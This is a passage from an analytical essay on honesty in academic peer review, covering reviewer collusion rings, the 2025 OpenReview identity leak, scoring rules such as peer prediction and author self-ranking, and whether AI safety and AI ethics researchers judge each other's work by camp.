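Reviewers have more to gain by cooperating. In a collusion ring, a group of researchers arranges to review one another's papers and give them high scores. Michael Littman wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2021 about a case at an unnamed AI conference. The members told each other the titles of their papers, hid their conflicts of interest and bid to review the papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts, then wrote very positive reviews. Some changed their names in the reviewing system during discussion, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers. Members occasionally threatened honest reviewers whose names they had discovered.

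Littman was relaying unpublished findings from the conference's programme chairs, so outsiders cannot check the details. He saw no reason to doubt them, and he wrote that senior researchers had trapped some people into taking part. Investigations at several AI conferences in 2024 and 2025 found 94 reviewer profiles that involved fake identities.

Xing and Brian describe a newer arrangement among strangers. They reproduce three public threads in which people looked for partners to bid on each other's papers and exchange high scores. One thread was for researchers working on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. Xing and Brian say such posts are easy to find and reappear every submission season, but give no count. The threads show that people offer to trade reviews and that others reply, but not how many trades take place or whether the partners keep their word.

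The rest of the paper is a model and a simulation, which start from the premise that such trades should collapse. Suppose an inflated review of her own paper is worth 10 units to a reviewer, while writing one for her partner takes her 4 units of effort and carries an expected punishment of 0.5 units. Her partner writes his review separately, so she is 4.5 units better off reviewing honestly, whatever he does. He can reason the same way. If both expect to be let down, neither has any reason to bid for the other's paper or even to reply to the post.

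Xing and Brian argue that repetition solves the colluders' problem. Authors see their own reviews, so they can tell whether a partner assigned to their paper kept the deal. Another deadline comes up within months, and members of an online group can remember who cheated. In the example, suppose that a bid lowers the reviewer's payoff by 0.3 units and gives a 30% chance of getting the partner's paper. Each round then has an expected benefit of 3 units and an expected loss of 1.65. The trade can last if the reviewer values the next round at least 55% as much as the current one, after allowing for the chance that the partnership ends. If a language model cuts the effort of writing the review from 4 units to 0.8, as Xing and Brian assume, the threshold drops to 23%.

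They also simulated a conference with 6,000 submissions. Trading with one partner raised the chance of acceptance from 25% to 28.2%. When 5% of reviewers colluded using the most sophisticated strategy, they displaced 70 honest papers. The average quality of accepted papers barely changed, because the papers that gained and lost places were all near the borderline. These results depend on assumptions about rewards, penalties and trust that nobody has measured, since conferences do not release the necessary data. The model also leaves out people who would refuse to cheat even if it benefited them.

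Catching colluders risks punishing innocent people. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) warned that a false accusation could damage a reviewer's reputation or lose her a paper. Xing and Brian set their detection methods to wrongly flag 5% of honest reviewers, which would mean about 900 people at a conference the size of ICLR. Even at that rate, the methods performed poorly.

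If one paper involves collusion, ICML's organisers may reject every paper by any of its authors, including authors who didn't know about the collusion. This gives senior researchers a reason to supervise their co-authors, but it could also discourage junior researchers from reporting a colleague they have written papers with.

### The OpenReview leak

Honest reviewers depend on anonymity to criticise people who could later harm them. On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview, the website it and many other conferences use for reviewing. The bug exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but someone had already collected details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the total, and ICLR found them circulating online. The next morning, ICLR's organisers found that someone had posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers.

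ICLR reported attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers, and found that outsiders had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. In its retrospective, it added that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores. The bug appeared at the start of the discussion stage, about three weeks before the leak became public. ICLR received reports that people may have exploited it as early as 11 November.

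The organisers froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its state before the discussion began, and gave each paper a new area chair. This undid any changes reviewers had made under pressure, but also honest changes of mind. The new chairs had to read the discussion and judge where it would have led. ICLR later said the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years. It banned community members who had taken part in the abuse, and it rejected their papers, though it said many cases came from outside the community.

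ICLR's two statements establish that exposure led to retaliation and pressure, but neither reports how many threats or bribes there were, or how many reviewers changed a score because of them. The leak did less damage at ACL Rolling Review, where reviewers had already finalised almost all their reviews. *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes the effect there as very minor.

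Fear of exposure could affect reviews even when no leak occurs. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, suggest that reviewers worried about retaliation may hedge or stick to borderline scores. They acknowledge that these reviews are hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement.

### Signed reviews in medicine

Medical journals have tested what happens when reviewers know in advance that authors will learn their names. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen et al., 1999) describes a trial with 125 papers at the BMJ. The researchers sent each paper to two reviewers and randomly chose one to be identified to the authors. Named and anonymous reviewers wrote reviews of similar quality and made similar recommendations. However, 35% of the reviewers who would be named declined to review,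 compared with 23% of those who would stay anonymous.

Walsh and colleagues got a different result at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* (*Open peer review*, 2000). They used only reviewers who had agreed to sign, about three-quarters of those they asked, and randomly assigned 408 manuscripts to signed or unsigned review. The signed reviews were better and more courteous, and more of them recommended publication.

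If reviewers soften their verdicts out of fear, signed reviews should be kinder. The psychiatry trial fits that prediction, but the BMJ trial does not. *Peer review and the publication process* records the complaint that anonymity lets reviewers be needlessly harsh. If so, kinder reviews may also be more honest. The reviewers with the most to fear were probably among those who refused to take part. None of the trials resembles the ICLR leak, where reviewers had expected to stay anonymous and strangers could pressure them while their scores still counted.

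### Safety, ethics and bias papers

These studies provide very little evidence about AI safety, ethics or bias research. The NeurIPS experiments drew papers at random from the whole conference, so they may have included some from these fields, but the organisers did not report separate results for them. The WSDM experiment covered web search and data mining. The thread on adversarial examples is the collusion evidence closest to AI safety, but a single thread cannot show whether trading is more or less common there than elsewhere.

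The 2021 NeurIPS experiment recorded how often reviewers flagged papers that might cause ethical problems, such as discrimination or privacy violations, whether or not the papers were about ethics. Of the papers reviewed by two sets of committees, one set flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. Chance would produce an overlap of one paper or fewer, so agreement was better than chance but still very low. Beygelzimer and colleagues attributed the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag.

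Reviewers are probably less candid in AI safety and ethics than in machine learning as a whole. In a small field, they are more likely to recognise an anonymous author and to meet that author again. Safety and ethics researchers also disagree about which problems matter. Importance is an easy pretext for rejecting a paper from the other camp because, according to Wang and colleagues, nobody can reliably check it when a conference makes its decision.

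## Can reviewing rules make an honest report the best choice?

Conference organisers cannot tell whether a reviewer believes her score, and they cannot check it against the paper's true quality, which nobody knows when the conference makes its decisions. Economists and computer scientists have therefore looked for rules that make an honest score the reviewer's best choice even when the paper's quality is unknown.

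### Paying reviewers to predict each other

Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with one another is the simplest idea, but it fails because it can reward a reviewer for hiding what she found. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) explained this in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. In their example, half of all products are good, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of the good products and 45% of the bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to report a good one 54% of the time. If she is paid for matching his report, she will hide her complaint. A reviewer who finds a subtle error in a famous group's paper may likewise expect her colleague to miss it.

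Miller and his co-authors proposed a method they called peer prediction. The reviewer only has to give her verdict. The organisers use it to work out how likely a second reviewer is to call the paper sound, then pay the first reviewer according to how accurate that prediction is.

As in the earlier conference chair example, suppose a paper is equally likely to be sound or weak, and each private reading is right 80% of the time. A reviewer who reads the paper as sound expects an honest colleague to say "sound" with probability 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and one who reads it as weak expects this with probability 0.32. The organisers turn her verdict into a prediction of how likely her colleague is to say "sound", using 0.68 if she says "sound" and 0.32 if she says "weak". They pay her 1 minus the squared error of that prediction, counting her colleague's verdict as 1 for "sound" and 0 for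 "weak".

| Situation | Average payment if she says "sound" | Average payment if she says "weak" |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the paper sound, and her colleague is honest | 0.7824 | 0.6528 |
| She thinks the paper weak, and her colleague is honest | 0.6528 | 0.7824 |
| Her colleague always says "sound" | 0.8976 | 0.5376 |

If her colleague is honest, she loses about 0.13 by lying. She will still lie if the lie is worth more than that to her, perhaps because it helps a friend. Miller and colleagues suggested multiplying all the payments until they outweigh such outside interests. If helping her friend is worth 0.5, the organisers would have to pay about four times as much.

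How much a reviewer loses by lying also depends on how well reviewers' readings match. If each reading were right only 65% of the time, a reviewer would lose 0.0081 by lying, one-sixteenth as much. Peer prediction is therefore weakest for papers that honest reviewers find hard to judge.

The last row of the table shows a more serious flaw. If everyone always says "sound", each reviewer earns 0.8976, more than anyone earns by being honest. A reviewer who says "weak" while the others say "sound" gets only 0.5376. Raising the payments makes this worse, because it increases the reward for empty praise as well as the penalty for lying.

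To deter collusion among raters, Miller and colleagues suggested deducting another rater's earnings from each rater's payment, so that the group as a whole could not profit. In the example, honesty and universal praise would then both earn nothing on average, although praise would still save reviewers from having to read the paper. Miller and colleagues also suggested choosing the second rater at random after the reports were in, and sending suspicious cases to an outside expert.

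Miller and colleagues had no complete answer for a reviewer who knows something about how her colleague will judge a paper. If she knows that he admires the author, she can predict his verdict better by considering his taste as well as the paper. They compared her to Prendergast's yes men and concluded that no scoring rule could recover her own opinion alone. They recommended asking for separate ratings on several dimensions, so that nothing else a reviewer knew would help her predict the other reviewers' ratings.

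The organisers also need good estimates of how often papers are sound and how often reviewers are right. Past reviews could provide these for an established conference, but not for a new topic or for reviewers with very different standards. Miller and colleagues described their paper as a conceptual roadmap, and it contains no trial with real reviewers. They cited a laboratory experiment by Nelson and Bessler in which people learned, with training and feedback, that honest reports earned the most under a similar scoring rule. The experiment suggests that people can understand the incentive, but not that it would outweigh loyalty to a friend or concern for their own career.

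### Making empty praise worthless

In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring rule he called a Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The rule rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, and separately rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose a large group reviews a sound paper under the assumptions above. About 80% say "sound". Those reviewers predict that 68% of the group will say "sound", and the rest predict 32%, so the average prediction is about 60%. "Sound" is more common than predicted, so it earns a reward. If everyone had agreed in advance to say "sound", they would all predict 100%, and the answer would earn nothing.

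Prelec proved his main result for a very large group, but a conference paper usually has only three or four reviewers. Later researchers have compared reviewers across many papers instead. In *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) say that a version by Kong and Schoenebeck, which uses information theory, offers stronger guarantees than the original method.

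A simple scoring rule shows why comparing verdicts across papers helps. Two reviewers each earn 1 point if their verdicts on the same paper match, and lose 1 point if their verdicts on two different papers match. Honest reviewers match 68% of the time on the same paper and 50% of the time on different papers, so they earn 0.18 points on average. Reviewers who praise everything match in both cases, so the point they gain is always cancelled by the point they lose.

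Reviewers could still beat this rule by agreeing to judge papers on something easier to see than quality. Suppose half the papers come from famous laboratories, and both reviewers praise exactly those. They will agree on every paper they both review, and their verdicts on different papers will match half the time, so they will score 0.5 points, far more than they would by reviewing honestly. Hiding authors' names would help, but reviewers could instead praise papers with long proofs or expensive experiments.

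Srinivasan and Morgenstern worked on a different problem, how to fund the rewards. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su, 2023) describes their proposal, in which authors would bid virtual money to have their papers reviewed and earn it by writing good reviews. The auction follows a standard design in which winners pay for the loss they impose on other bidders, so nobody gains by misstating what a review is worth to them. But the auction doesn't identify which reviews are good. Srinivasan and Morgenstern used peer prediction for that, so their proposal depends on solving the problem of empty praise.

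Peer prediction could be used outside conferences wherever someone can collect and reward independent verdicts on the same work. A laboratory could ask several employees for sealed opinions of a project, although people who talk every day can easily coordinate their answers. A client could hire two outside evaluators and score each one's report against the other's, but the client sets the payments, and an evaluator who wants more work from that client has a strong reason to please it. The method cannot be applied to public commentary, because nobody pays the commentators.

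An easier method works for claims that someone will later test. Miller and colleagues noted that raters can be scored against the outcome once it is public, as weather forecasters are. Under this scoring, agreeing with other raters doesn't help if they are all wrong.

### Asking authors to rank their own papers

The statistician Weijie Su instead used the fact that many authors submit several papers to the same conference and probably know which is best. Under his Isotonic Mechanism, an author ranks her papers before the reviews arrive. The organisers then adjust the reviewers' scores so that no paper scores below one she ranked lower, keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible.

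*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four papers that reviewers scored 8, 7, 4 and 3. Their author agrees with the reviewers about the best and worst papers but thinks the third is better than the second. The mechanism replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, so the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

*You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (Su, 2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, an author who ranks her own papers does best by ranking them honestly. She must know their true order, and reviewers' errors must follow the same pattern for all of them. Her total benefit must also be the sum of the benefits from each paper, with each extra point in a paper's score worth at least as much to her as the one before.

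That last assumption, called convexity, is the most doubtful. Suppose an author's papers would score 8, 5 and 5. If she ranks the best one first, the scores stay the same. If she ranks it last, the mechanism averages all three and gives each a 6. An author who values each paper at the square of its score gets 114 from honesty and 108 from lying, so she tells the truth. But if the conference accepts every paper that scores at least 6, and she wants as many acceptances as possible, lying gets her three instead of one.

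Zhang and colleagues pointed out this weakness and designed a replacement. In its simplest form, the conference reviews an author's papers in the order she ranks them and stops at the first rejection. If she puts a weak paper first, the conference may reject it and never review her best one. This rule makes honest ranking optimal without the convexity assumption. They also developed gentler versions and estimated from simulations and past ICLR data that sequential review could save about 20% of reviewing work, but they did not test it on authors with papers at stake.

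All these rules aim to make authors honest, and they do less about dishonest reviewers. If a reviewer marks down only an author's best paper, her own ranking of her papers may reveal the problem. If hostile reviewers take two points off everything she submits, the order of her papers stays the same, and the Isotonic Mechanism leaves the scores two points too low. It therefore cannot correct a prejudice against an author or her whole camp.

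### The ICML experiment and the dispute over incentives

In 2023, Su and colleagues asked ICML authors to rank their submissions, and 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers. To test the rankings, the researchers picked one reviewer's score for each paper at random, adjusted it with the mechanism and compared the result with the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

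The rankings were still very noisy. Before authors replied to the reviews, their top-ranked papers averaged 4.80 out of 10 and their lowest-ranked papers averaged 4.50. For 42% of authors, the paper they ranked lowest scored at least as well as the one they ranked highest.

The comparison also measures how well adjusted scores predict other reviewers' scores. If most reviewers undervalue a certain kind of research, a mechanism that predicts their scores accurately will reproduce the mistake. Citation evidence partly answers this objection. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) followed the same papers for 16 months and found that authors' rankings predicted citations. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, report that top-ranked papers received twice as many citations on average as those ranked lowest, and that 17 of the 22 most-cited papers had been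 ranked first by their authors. But authors may have promoted their favourites more, which would raise citations whatever the quality.

The researchers had told authors that their rankings would not affect decisions, so the experiment could not show whether authors would be honest when rankings did. Only 59.4% said they would probably give the same ranking if it affected decisions.

Several statisticians and AI researchers discussed this problem in comments on the paper. Su, Zhang and colleagues replied in May 2026 with *Rejoinder*, which summarises the objections. Authors might favour papers on which they are first author, and professors might favour students who are about to look for jobs. Koyejo and Haupt, and separately Bengio and Zhang, warned that authors might rank a safe paper low to help a borderline one get accepted, as in the example above.

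Weichen Wang and Chengchun Shi added in *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) that big conferences take place every year, so authors could try different strategies and learn which worked. They proposed instead asking reviewers to rank the papers they review. This would remove the effect of a reviewer who is harsh to everyone, because harshness does not change her ranking, but she could still put a friend's paper first.

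Critics also worried about fairness, since the mechanism helps most when an author has many papers. In the 2023 data, it reduced squared error by about 15% for authors who ranked two papers and by more than half for the two authors who ranked 17. Su's team showed that dividing long lists by topic would narrow the gap. They accepted that strategic ranking was a valid concern and argued for starting with uses where authors would gain little from ranking dishonestly.

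ICML tried this in 2026. Authors could submit rankings of their papers, and the organisers compared the adjusted scores with the reviewers' scores. Area chairs learned how far the two differed but not in which direction, and could then re-examine the reviews or recruit another reviewer. An author who ranked a weak paper first might therefore draw more attention to it without the area chair learning that she thought it deserved a higher score.

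This arrangement has real consequences, but it does not meet the conditions of Su's proof. Most papers have several authors, and ICML averages the adjusted scores from each author's ranking. According to Su and Su, this averaging had reduced errors the most in earlier trials. But in the 2024 paper, Su and colleagues warned that simple averaging does not generally guarantee honest rankings, unlike two other methods they tested.

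Su's team said in May that a randomised experiment was under way at ICML and that they expected to report findings later in 2026. Two members, including Weijie Su, were also the officials running the policy. They disclosed this, but an independent analysis would be more convincing. A grant agency could use the mechanism for applicants with several proposals, and a laboratory for teams with several projects. It has no obvious use for public criticism, where the target may have only one paper and the critic gives no score.

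### Separating reviews from reviewers' own papers

Some rules for assigning papers to reviewers are meant to remove the motive to mark down competing papers, rather than to reward honesty. Under these rules, called strategyproof, a reviewer's verdicts have little or no effect on her own paper's chances.

One way to make an honest report the best choice is to split the researchers into two groups, have each group review only the other's papers, and give each group a fixed number of places. A reviewer then cannot free a place for her own paper by rejecting one from the other group. But with fixed quotas, a good paper in a strong group may lose its place to a worse one in a weak group. Papers with authors in both groups also need special treatment, and the best experts on a paper may be in the same group as its authors, and so unable to review it.

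Strategyproof rules do not prevent bias from friendship, fear or loyalty to a camp. With two groups, friends on opposite sides can review each other. With three groups in a circle, where A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A, friends could not swap reviews directly, but they could still return the favour at the next conference. A reviewer with no stake in the result also has no particular reason to read carefully.

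The US National Science Foundation tested an incentive for reviewers. Grant applicants each ranked seven proposals by other applicants, and their own chance of funding depended partly on the quality of their reviews. Zhang and colleagues, who describe the experiment, do not report whether it made reviewers more candid. Any such scheme needs a measure of review quality, and if that measure is agreement with other reviewers, applicants have a reason to guess the majority view.

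Separation rules could also work well in other places where assessors compete with the people they assess. For example, a laboratory could bar employees from rating projects that compete with theirs for computing budget. But assignment rules cannot control who comments on a rival's work in public.

### Credits for good reviews

Two proposals from 2026 would reward reviewers with credits. In *Position*, Zhong (2026) suggests a currency called OpenReview Points that several conferences would share. A standard review might earn 1 point and an emergency review 2, and an outstanding reviewer might get 3 more. Five points would let a reviewer decline an assignment, 50 would buy an extra expert review of a disputed paper, and 100 would pay for conference registration. Organisers could also deduct points for bad reviewing.

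Farooq and Iqbal propose a system in which researchers need credits to submit papers and earn them by writing good reviews. The number of credits needed would rise when submissions exceed the supply of reviewers, and new authors would receive some starting credits. They plan a randomised trial at a software-engineering workshop in 2026–2027, after testing the system in simulations.

Credits would probably persuade more people to review, but their effect on honesty depends on who awards them and for what. Farooq and Iqbal propose combining authors' ratings with measures of how specific a review is and how well it agrees with the senior reviewer's assessment. They would hide identities when authors rate reviews, but authors would still know whether a review was favourable. Su and colleagues cite a study of 1,313 reviews in which authors were most satisfied with reviews recommending acceptance,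 although the best reviews asked for revisions. Credits based on authors' ratings could therefore encourage flattery, and rewarding agreement could encourage reviewers to defer to the senior reviewer.

Conferences already use simpler rewards and penalties. ICML 2026 offered free registration to the top 25% of reviewers and warned that it might reject all the papers of reviewers who failed in their duties, according to Agarwal and colleagues. In 2025 the computer-vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted, because it judged that some of their authors had been highly irresponsible reviewers. Zhong argues that a penalty this harsh suits only blatant cases, such as abandoning a review, and that points would allow smaller penalties for lesser faults. But points would not help organisers detect a careful, polite review that the reviewer doesn't believe.

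Credits would be hard to extend beyond conferences. A laboratory could award them for useful internal criticism, but the managers awarding them might run the projects that staff criticise. An outside evaluator who depends on a client for income and access would have little use for free conference registration.

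## Do AI safety and AI ethics researchers judge work by camp?

Reviewing rules can limit the damage from one reviewer's friendship or grudge, but they do little about a prejudice that most reviewers in a field share. AI safety and AI ethics researchers have accused each other of this kind of prejudice. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) quotes a 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing expert who had just joined OpenAI to work on safety. Aaronson said he had thought until recently that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström thought this was exaggerated but partly true.

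### The pause letter and the quarrel over attention

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes how other researchers who also worked on AI's harms to society criticized the signatories for giving too much attention to speculative risks and ignoring harms that the industry was already causing.

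Bristow and colleagues collected each side's complaints about the other. Ethics researchers say that safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence and rely on a faulty analogy with nuclear weapons. They describe safety researchers as a narrow elite who neglect harms to minorities, and some trace AI safety's ideas to eugenics. Many believe that talk of extinction diverts money and regulators' attention from present problems.

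Safety researchers reply that ethics researchers dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments, and often with insults, such as calling concern about it a fetish or a pseudo-religion. They say critics who allege a corrupt ideology are lumping together distinct ideas. Some also object that people face social and professional punishment for raising serious concerns in good faith. Ethics researchers similarly complain that companies penalised some of them for speaking up about algorithmic harms.

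Only some of these complaints are about the quality of the research. Giving a probability without evidence is a fault in a safety researcher's work. Her education and social background may help explain why she chose her topic, but they cannot show that her experiment is wrong.

Häggström, who says his own work is mostly in AI safety, expected to find each side telling the other to stop taking up attention. He concluded that these demands came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He based this on his reading and on conversations with safety researchers, who may have spoken more tactfully about ethics researchers to him than they do in private.

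Häggström also looked at whether publicity for AI safety hurts AI ethics. Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially in 2023, after the pause letter and a second open letter on extinction risk. But GPT-4 came out in the same period and could have caused much of the growth. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first encountered AI safety concerns showed more support for dealing with ethics problems. Häggström called the evidence inconclusive, though it does count against critics who are certain that safety crowds out ethics.

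His explanation of the dispute is less convincing. He argued that ethics researchers rarely explain why they reject the case for existential risk, and that the explanations they do give are usually weak. He inferred that they probably lack strong arguments, and looked for psychological reasons for their views. But a researcher who studies biased hiring software may not have spent much time on arguments about superintelligence. Some critics of AI safety also speculate about motives instead of assessing arguments, suggesting that people raise the alarm about extinction to distract the public.

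Bristow and colleagues call the picture of two camps a caricature. The groups overlap, disagree internally and leave out many people who share some views with each. Both think technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same policies. The usual labels are also misleading, because discrimination is hardly a "short-term" problem and people harmed by it could reasonably call it a safety issue. Bristow and colleagues thought the main real disagreement was about how likely AI is to escape human control. That disagreement also affects whether people think those who warn about the risk are acting in good faith.

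Another division may matter more in peer review than the one between safety and ethics. In 2020 NeurIPS introduced ethics reviews and required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, which set off a heated argument. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022), in *Atomist or Holist?*, describe it as a conflict between "atomists", who want to keep facts separate from values, and "holists", who think that is impossible. An atomist might accept a technically sound paper on facial recognition that a holist would reject because of how governments could use it. Both could be saying what they think, and neither needs to belong to the safety or ethics camp.

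### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often researchers in the two fields work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, papers that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed. They labeled each author based on that author's papers.

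Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same field. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure can be higher than both because each cross-field collaboration lowers both fields' figures but counts only once in the total. The percentages imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between safety researchers, 36 were between ethics researchers and 17 crossed fields. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of their collaborations would have crossed fields.

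These three percentages are exactly consistent with each other if every author belongs to one field or the other. But 51% of the authors had mixed labels, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted them. If they left these authors out, they removed the people most likely to connect the fields, and 83.1% overstates the separation. Their method also creates some separation because it labels authors by their papers, so two people who have only published together will always have the same label.

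Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. Of these chains, 58.0% passed through the 1% of authors with the most collaborators, or about 46 people. They presented this as a sign that the connection is fragile, but the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration exists because a few people have many co-authors, whatever their field. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

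The two fields are therefore fairly separate, at least at these conferences, but this does not show that their researchers judge each other unfairly. They may seldom write papers together because they study different things, as heart surgeons and dermatologists do.

The separation between the fields could still affect reviews. Reviewers are assigned partly based on their own publications, so a safety paper will probably go mostly to safety researchers, who may share the author's assumptions and fail to question them. Hostility between the fields is more likely to affect public comments and competition for grants, where members of one field judge the other more often.

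Even if ethics researchers gave safety papers lower scores than safety researchers do, the reason would be unclear. The ethics researchers might be prejudiced, might not understand the methods, or might see real faults that safety researchers overlook. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter can give reviewers versions of a paper that differ only in their findings.

### Judging a method by its results

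*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) describes an experiment of this kind with psychologists. Behaviourists at the time recommended rewarding children for schoolwork, while their critics argued that rewards could make children lose interest in the work. Mahoney wrote a fictitious study of the question and sent it to 75 reviewers for a behaviourist journal, 67 of whom returned a review.

All the reviewers read the same introduction and description of the method. One group saw results showing that rewards did no harm, and for another Mahoney swapped the labels on the data so that the results supported the critics. A third group saw no results, and two more saw ambiguous results with a discussion favouring one side or the other. The reviewers scored the paper on a scale from 0 to 6.

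| Version of the paper | Score for the method | Recommendation to publish | Reviewers who pointed out an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results supported behaviourists | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results contradicted behaviourists | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous results, discussion supported behaviourists | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous results, discussion contradicted behaviourists | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

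The error in the last column was an accident. Mahoney's method section described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Reviewers were nearly three times as likely to point this out when they disliked the results. To explain this sort of pattern, several psychologists have proposed that people accept arguments they agree with at face value and scrutinise the others (Edwards, 1996).

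Reviewers were about as willing to recommend the paper with no results as with supportive ones, so they seem to have punished unwelcome results more than they rewarded welcome ones. They were harshest on ambiguous results, whichever way the discussion leaned, so loyalty to a theory was not all that affected their scores. Each group had only 12 to 14 reviewers, and Mahoney inferred their beliefs from the journal they reviewed for.

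Mahoney could count only the reviewers who mentioned the error. Some of the others may have noticed it and kept quiet to help a paper they liked, which would be withholding. But most of the bias was probably sincere. When Mahoney asked reviewers how closely their scores for the method would match other people's, they predicted an average agreement of 0.69, where 1 would be perfect, but the actual figure was 0.03. Reviewers who expected others to score the paper much as they did presumably believed their own scores.

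*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) reports two studies. In the first, science graduate students gave higher ratings to research that agreed with what they already believed. The second tested scientists on both sides of a dispute. Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists, who study claims of telepathy and similar powers, and 131 sceptics. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post summarising the work, reports that 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied.

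Koehler asked them to judge a made-up telepathy experiment. He varied the quality of its methods, such as how well the experimenters separated the sender from the receiver, and whether it found evidence of telepathy. Both groups preferred experiments that supported their own view. The sceptics showed a slightly stronger preference, but the difference was only marginally significant. Sceptics generally see themselves as the side that insists on good methods, so a reputation for rigour doesn't guarantee that a group will avoid this bias.

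EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals received one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the treatment worked. Those who read that it worked gave the same methods higher scores and found fewer errors. Reviewers might prefer studies that find something, but that preference cannot explain Mahoney's main result, because both of his clear-cut versions reported a difference between the groups of children. It does not explain Koehler's sceptics either, since they preferred the experiments that found nothing.

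People's beliefs also affect how important they think a finding is. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before reading about it. Those whose predictions matched the outcome rated the method more highly and thought the findings more important and interesting. This matters for AI safety and ethics because the two fields disagree so much about which problems are important.

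Some of this behaviour is reasonable, because an unexpected result is some evidence that the method is flawed. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that rewards do no harm. She thinks a study's method is equally likely to be good or useless. A good method gives the right answer 90% of the time and a useless one half the time. If the study finds no harm, her confidence that the method is good should rise from 50% to about 62%. If it finds harm, her confidence should fall to about 26%.

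Two camps with opposite beliefs could therefore each rate the other's methods as poor without anyone being dishonest or irrational. But an error in a paper is still an error when readers like the results. If each side looks for errors only in results it dislikes, its members will rely most on the papers they have checked least. A reviewer can reduce the harm by saying when the result is her reason for doubting the method, so that an editor with different beliefs can discount her score.

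None of these experiments tested AI researchers. Safety and ethics researchers probably share the bias, since it appeared among behaviourists, parapsychologists and sceptics, but the experiments cannot show how strong it is in either field. A direct test would give both groups the same study, for example on whether a language model deceives its users, with the results reversed for half of each group.

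### Going easy on allies

Researchers can also distort their assessments by going easy on members of their own camp. In the earlier example, the safety researcher thinks her friend's method for catching deceptive models is weak. Their friendship is one reason to say so gently. Another is that, in a small field, the friend may share an office with people who will decide on the researcher's next job or grant.

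Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how close these ties are. Many safety organisations rely on donors linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with the money available. The best-known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. It also funds much of the training of new researchers. It is Transformer's main funder, which the article discloses. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends or partners who work at a frontier laboratory or in their own office.

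Researchers in such a field can invite criticism and still receive very little. An author who asks for honest comments is promising not to take offence, but he cannot promise the same for his funder or the critic's potential employers. Suppose a critique would save the field $1 million by ending a weak project, but would reduce the critic's chance of a $200,000 grant by five percentage points. Publishing it would cost her $10,000 on average, and she would get none of the savings. She might still publish, but many people in her position would work on something else instead.

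Newcomers have further reasons to be careful. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety research, people must earn the trust of existing members, and working professionally on AI alignment is not enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on people he already knew than to vet a stranger. Choosing people this way saves time, but it also makes personal relationships more valuable and quarrels more damaging.

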